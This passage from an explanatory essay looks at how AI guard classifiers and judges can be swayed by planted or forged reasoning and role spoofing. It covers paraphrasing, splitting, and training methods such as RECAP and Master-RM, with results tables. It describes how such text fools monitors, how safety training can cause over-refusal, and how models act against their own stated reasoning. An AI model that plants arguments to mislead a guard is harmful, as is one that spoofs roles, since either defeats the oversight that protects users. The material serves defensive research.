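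A faithful paraphrase also keeps the argument, so a false claim about an earlier check would survive. The claim might even sound more certain, since rewording a model's reasoning removed much of its hesitation in a study by von Recum and colleagues. The greater danger is that the paraphrase changes what the guard judges. If the second model condenses the review and leaves out the murderer's name, the defence itself causes the guard to pass it wrongly. A paraphrase could also remove a hint that depends on a pun or, on other platforms, the exact insult that breaks a rule. The second model reads the planted text too, which may sway it.

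To limit this damage, the forum could have the guard judge both the original and the paraphrase, and flag the post if either verdict is "violation". This is the opposite of how auto mode's second stage works. The paraphrase can only add flags, so the forum can't pass more violations or block fewer harmless posts than it would by judging the original alone. If the guard blocks 5% of harmless reviews as written and another 2% only when they are paraphrased, the forum blocks 7%.

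With splitting, the guard judges each passage separately, and the forum rejects the post if any passage breaks the rule. The guard would then read the sentence that names the murderer without the note beneath it. This protects only against arguments that are in a different passage from the spoiler, because the guard would otherwise still read the two together.

Splitting also multiplies the chances of a false block. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless passage with probability f, and its errors are independent, it blocks a harmless post of n passages with probability

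1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1% and ten passages, that is 9.6%. Errors within one post are probably related, which would make the true figure lower.

Some violations appear only when passages are read together. One paragraph might say that the victim's brother is the killer, and another might give the brother's name. Anthropic's classifier avoids a similar problem with commands by treating a chain of them as a single action. If the agent writes a program and later runs it, the classifier judges what the program contains. An exemption can also depend on text outside the passage, such as a spoiler warning in the title, so the software would have to attach the title to every passage.

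A variant that keeps the context has the guard judge the whole post, then judge it again with each passage removed in turn. Removing text should not normally make a review reveal more, so if the complete post passes but a shortened version fails, the missing passage may have swayed the guard, and a moderator should look at it. The passage might still be innocent, such as a spoiler warning or a statement that the plot summary was a joke. For a post of ten passages, the forum would pay for 11 classifications instead of one, and because the guard's verdicts vary by chance, each extra run could raise a false alarm.

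## Can a guard be trained to recover from reasoning it did not produce?

The film forum can't separate the note from the review without risking losing part of the review, so its guard has to read a false argument and still reach the right verdict. Developers have trained models to do something close to this in two ways. They have taught a judge to reject text that sounds like reasoning but answers nothing, and they have started a chat model's reasoning from a flawed passage and rewarded the model for recovering.

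### Empty openings as negative examples

Zhao and colleagues had found judges accepting responses that open like reasoning and then stop, so they trained judges called Master-RM to reject such responses. They started with 160,000 examples released by other researchers, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. For 20,000 random examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence NO. Such a sentence usually restates the task and gives no information about the answer. None of the 20,000 sentences matched any of the ten near-empty responses used in the test.

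They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples. Comparing the smaller model with an existing judge, Multi-sub RM, shows the effect of the extra sentences, because Multi-sub RM is the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the original 160,000 examples. The last two columns give accuracy on two public sets of ordinary answers labeled by people.

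| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Highest single rate | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM-7B (180,000) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| Master-RM-32B (180,000) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% | 86.80% |

Ordinary training on the judging task lowered the average false-pass rate by 11.5 points, and adding the 20,000 truncated answers lowered it by one more. The trained judges also used their own prompts, which may account for part of the first drop. The truncated answers helped more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Master-RM-7B's remaining false passes all came from the collection of open-ended questions, which is the closest of the five to a guard's borderline cases.

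Ordinary training helped a surprising amount, given that the verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which often accepts empty responses. The responses it labelled were full ones, which it judges well, and the smaller model evidently learned the task from those labels without picking up the larger model's weakness.

The truncated answers did little harm to ordinary judging. Master-RM-7B was about half a point less accurate than Multi-sub RM on one collection and about two points more accurate on the other. Its agreement with people on 500 responses was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multi-sub RM scored 0.91 and the untrained model scored 0.80.

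A guard's developer couldn't copy this recipe directly. All 20,000 added examples had the same label, which was safe because an opening without an answer is always a wrong answer. A review followed by a passage of reasoning may or may not contain a spoiler, so if the forum labelled every such post "violation", the guard would learn to treat reasoning as a violation. Zhao and colleagues also tested only openings, leaving later cues in a chain, such as apparent self-checking, to future work.

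### Rewarding a model for changing course

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAP, a method that trains on longer arguments with real content. It addresses the weakness seen in the experiments on inserted thoughts, where models often continued whatever reasoning they had been given.

The researchers first measured that weakness on 313 harmful requests. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from them. On average, the share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. When the other four models continued from the opening of the safest model's reasoning instead, their average share rose from 44% to 64%. A model from another family, Qwen3-4B, became less safe with either opening, because its own reasoning had been better than both.

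Peng and colleagues attribute this to how developers usually train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, but the model always starts from its own reasoning, so it rarely has to recover from a bad argument that someone else began. In RECAP, the model sometimes has to continue from flawed reasoning that another model produced. For some harmful requests, this reasoning comes from a weakly aligned model and leans towards complying, while for some harmless requests it comes from an overcautious model and leans towards refusing.

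The model writes 16 continuations of each prompt, and each receives a reward R for its final answer. A guard model, Granite Guardian, supplies the reward for safety, and another model scores whether a harmless request got a helpful answer. The training compares each continuation with the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose that four of the 16 continuations recover from the flawed opening and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the four that recovered and −0.58 for the others. Training then maximises the average over tokens of

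min(ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A_i), for tokens after the flawed opening only.

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training makes tokens from successful continuations more likely and tokens from failed ones less likely, while the clip function limits how much each update can gain from the change. The update excludes the flawed opening, so the model never learns to write it. All 16 continuations share that opening, so any difference in reward must come from what the model wrote next. The method discards the prompt if all 16 fail completely, so training strengthens an ability to recover that the model already shows some of the time.

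The main experiment used 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the requests began with about 500 words of flawed reasoning, and none of the mathematics problems did.

### Why both directions matter

The overcautious openings prevent a model from earning the reward just by refusing more often, as it could if every flawed opening favored compliance. After an overcautious opening, the model has to reason its way out of a refusal to earn the reward.

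An experiment with only unsafe openings gives some evidence that this risk is real. As the researchers raised the share of harmful requests with such an opening from 25% to 100%, the share of harmless requests answered helpfully fell from 96.0% to 89.8% on one test and from 94.4% to 88.8% on another. At 25%, the model still answered more harmless requests helpfully on both tests than it did when trained with no flawed openings, so that share didn't cause over-refusal.

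Leaving some prompts unaltered also helps. When every harmful request came with a flawed opening, safety on disguised requests fell from 85.8% to 80.4%. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to the model never having to start safe reasoning by itself. Safe openings produced worse results than no openings, because the model could earn the reward by continuing them.

### What RECAP changed

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama. "Standard training" means the same reinforcement learning and prompts, but without flawed openings.

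| Test (higher is better) | Original | Standard training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same with a flawed opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Disguised harmful requests (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| Harmless requests, helpful answers (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Harmless requests, helpful answers (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
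| Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

Standard training made this model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP made it safer still without increasing those refusals or reducing its math performance. A 14-billion-parameter model gained less from RECAP. Standard training had already raised its score on plain harmful requests to 99% without making it refuse more harmless ones. With a flawed opening, however, it scored only 80.5% after standard training, compared with 98.1% after RECAP.

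A guard supplied the safety reward and GPT-4o scored most of the safety tests, so the trained model might have learned only to score well with automatic judges. Three people therefore rated 250 of the answers. They found 92.8% of RECAP's answers safe, compared with 82.0% after standard training.

The training also worked on flawed openings from a model that wasn't used to produce the training data. Peng and colleagues trained another model on openings from either a Qwen-based model or a Llama model, then tested it with openings from a different Qwen-based model. It gave safe answers more than 99% of the time with either training source.

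They also tested whether the recovery lasted. After the 8-billion-parameter model finished an answer, they told it to start again and supplied the flawed opening once more. Over three rounds, its safety fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%, compared with a fall from 79.2% to 69.7% for the model with standard training.

### What would change for a guard

A guard's reward is simpler because the training data already contain the correct label, so the guard would earn 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. But with only two possible verdicts, it can often be right for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found this problem in reward models, a kind of judge used in training. Reward models trained only on outcomes had accuracy comparable to those trained with other methods. However, their rationales matched the expected reasons less often than before training, by 4% on familiar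 data and 7% on new data. Rewarding the rationale as well prevented this decline.

The film forum could do this with little effort. Its developers would add the planted passages to the training posts themselves, so they would know exactly which words were planted. They could require the guard to quote the sentence behind its verdict and withhold the reward if the quotation came from the planted passage.

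The flawed text also appears in a different place. RECAP puts it in the model's own output, under the tag for reasoning, while the forum's note arrives in the user message before the guard has written anything. The training formula still works, with no opening to exclude, but the guard should learn to avoid beginning the flawed chain, whereas RECAP teaches a model to correct one it has already begun. Flawed openings might still be useful as a second exercise, to prepare the guard for runs in which it has already repeated the note's claim.

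RECAP improved safety on disguised requests, where all the misleading text was in the input. This suggests that some of the benefit carries over from output to input, but those tests didn't measure forged reasoning separately.

A guard would also need more than RECAP's two combinations. Every flawed opening in RECAP pointed the wrong way. If every planted argument in a guard's training did the same, the guard could earn a perfect reward by returning the opposite of whatever the argument concluded. A member could then get a spoiler published by arguing that it broke the rule. To prevent this, the argument's conclusion must carry no information about the correct verdict:

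| Review | Planted argument for "no violation" | Planted argument for "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Names the murderer | Correct verdict: "violation" | Correct verdict: "violation" |
| Gives nothing away | Correct verdict: "no violation" | Correct verdict: "no violation" |

If all four cells held equal numbers of examples, a guard that always followed the argument would be right half the time, and so would one that always reversed it. A guard could do better only by reading the review. But half of the arguments would then be correct, and Peng and colleagues found that a model learns little from openings it can safely continue. They compared only all-flawed and all-sound sets, so the best mixture for a guard is unknown.

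### Guards trained to look for disguised intent

No one appears to have published a guard trained on forged reasoning. The nearest work trains guards on disguised requests, such as a harmful question presented as part of a story.

In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to write a few sentences about a prompt's intent and any disguise before giving its verdict. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the correct labels, wrote the 1,000 training rationales. To see what the reasoning contributed, the researchers trained another version on the same examples with only the labels. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard caught, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

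| Version | Recall, adversarial prompts | Precision, adversarial prompts | F1, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.513 | 0.845 | 0.770 |
| Trained on labels alone | 0.845 | 0.789 | 0.860 |
| Trained on rationales and labels | 0.921 | 0.710 | 0.842 |

Training on the labels alone accounted for about four fifths of the gain in recall. Adding the rationales helped the guard catch more disguised requests but lowered its overall score. Asking the original guard to reflect, without any training, did not help. Each version was trained only once, and Lin and colleagues estimate that F1 could vary by one or two points between runs. The gap between the two trained versions is about that size.

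The higher recall came with many more false blocks. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 34 of the 945 harmless prompts, and the reasoning version flagged 142. The added errors were all on harmless prompts that resembled disguised harmful ones, for instance by using role-play. When the reasoning version missed a harmful prompt, its rationale typically described the purpose as educational or benign, so the guard had produced a justification for the disguise instead of detecting it. Lin and colleagues did not train or test the guard on forged reasoning.

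*DARWIN* (2026) is closer to RECAP because it also trains in both directions. During training, an automated opponent disguises harmful and harmless prompts until one misleads the guard, and the guard then learns the correct label for it. Disguising both kinds is meant to stop the guard from treating an elaborate format as a sign of bad intent. The same principle would apply to film reviews containing text that looks like reasoning.

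Other guards use written reasoning only during training. *DT-Guard* learns to identify the intent, then the category of harm, then the safety label, with extra training on cases where its repeated answers differ. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) first learns from written rationales and then compresses the steps into its hidden states. Developers could add planted arguments to either guard's training data, but they couldn't read how the guard handled such arguments once in use.

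### The cost of distrusting reasoning

Ye and colleagues have a general objection to training models to resist forged reasoning. If a model can't distinguish its own chain of thought from an imitation, it can resist the imitation only by giving less weight to everything that sounds like reasoning, including its own.

They expect three drawbacks. Attackers can keep revising a passage until it no longer looks suspicious. The model also has to use some of its capacity to check whether its reasoning is its own. Finally, if the model doesn't reliably act on its chain of thought, people can't rely on the chain to explain what it did. On the film forum, a guard might write that a review breaks no rule and then return "violation", and the moderator wouldn't know why.

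RECAP's results show little sign of the second drawback. The trained models solved mathematics problems at least as well as before, and the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains were 4% to 25% longer on the safety and refusal tests but shorter on mathematics. The evidence on the first drawback is encouraging but limited. The models still recovered after repeated resets and from openings written by unfamiliar models, but on five kinds of disguised request absent from training, between 12% and 21% of the answers were still unsafe. The tests also did not involve skilled people who could keep revising their attempts, the threat Ye and colleagues have in mind.

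The effect on explanations is mixed. On disguised requests with no inserted text, the RECAP model reconsidered in 74% of its chains, compared with 44% after standard training. It has evidently become more critical of its own reasoning, in line with the objection. But because it reconsiders in writing, a moderator can still follow how it reached its answer, even when it starts wrongly and then corrects the error.

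In a more troubling test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire chain of thought with flawed reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The two RECAP models still gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after standard training. This is a good safety result, but the answers contradicted the preceding reasoning, which would have led a reader to expect the model to comply. An attacker had supplied that chain, so the model had no reasoning of its own to be faithful to, but the test shows that it can disregard a complete argument without writing down why.

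The tests of RECAP also used flawed openings, so they don't show whether the trained models still benefit from sound ones. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tested both on models trained to solve reasoning problems from the beginnings of wrong solutions. When given the first 30% of a wrong solution, the base model lost 12.0 points of accuracy, while the two trained versions lost 6.5 and 3.3. The trained versions also gained less from the beginnings of correct solutions, which the researchers call a mild trade-off. This is the most direct evidence that learning to resist bad reasoning can weaken the use of good reasoning.

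The objection still overstates the choice a guard faces. The guard can check a passage against the review, whoever wrote the passage, so it doesn't have to accept or reject the passage as a whole. When the violation is plain, the check is easy and needn't make the guard discount sound reasoning. The objection is stronger when the review only hints at the murderer's identity, because the guard then has to weigh its own interpretation against the planted one, and being able to tell them apart would help.

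RECAP couldn't have taught its models that distinction, because it tagged the flawed text as the model's own reasoning. In the forum's case the tag is correct, and a guard could learn to use it.

### Training a guard to respect role tags

Some developers try to make the source of a text more prominent to the model. According to Ye and colleagues, one approach marks the source throughout the text instead of only at the start of each message, and another adds it to the model's internal representation of each token. The second is attractive for the forum because a member who imitates a style still can't change a signal that software attaches to each token.

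Other developers train the model to pay attention to the existing tags. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) studies this with a two-layer toy model that reads simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. When text in one role imitated another, one version of the model inferred the role from the message's wording, while another used the most recent role tag. So even a model this small can learn to use the tags.

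The researchers trained the toy model on a mixture of ordinary conversations and imitations, with the correct response to each. They included both the usual attack, in which a tool's output sounds like a user, and user messages that contained tool-like text. Without both, the model could learn that a certain kind of wording is always fake. They also fine-tuned a full-size language model against imitations of a role's content and, separately, against fake tags, to test whether resistance to one protects against the other. A guard's developers should run the same kind of test, because a guard that had really learned to read the tags should resist both.

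Training on roles can also lead a model to ignore the role tags. Ye and colleagues point to earlier evidence that if a role always goes with the same task or appears in the same place, the model may learn the task or the position instead. Guards are particularly at risk because their policy always comes first and the content they check always comes second. Even with training on role ranking, gpt-oss-safeguard resisted injected instructions less well than its parent models.

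The film forum could avoid this shortcut by training on pairs of examples that use identical words in different roles. Suppose its policy exempts twists that the trailer reveals, but only if the forum's own records confirm it. In one example, the operator's message states that the trailer names the murderer, and the correct verdict is "no violation". In the other, the same sentence appears in the member's post with nothing to confirm it, and the correct verdict is "violation". The guard can get both right only by using the source of the sentence. The forum would also have to vary the order of the messages so that the guard couldn't rely on position instead.

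A member's argument could still sway a guard that attributed every passage correctly. Training on role tags addresses mistaken authorship, while training on planted arguments in all four combinations teaches the guard to give little weight to a member's conclusion. A developer could train one guard with each method and a third with both, then compare their flip rates on forged passages and on plainly worded versions of the same arguments. If the tag training works as intended, it should lower the flip rate mainly on the forged passages.
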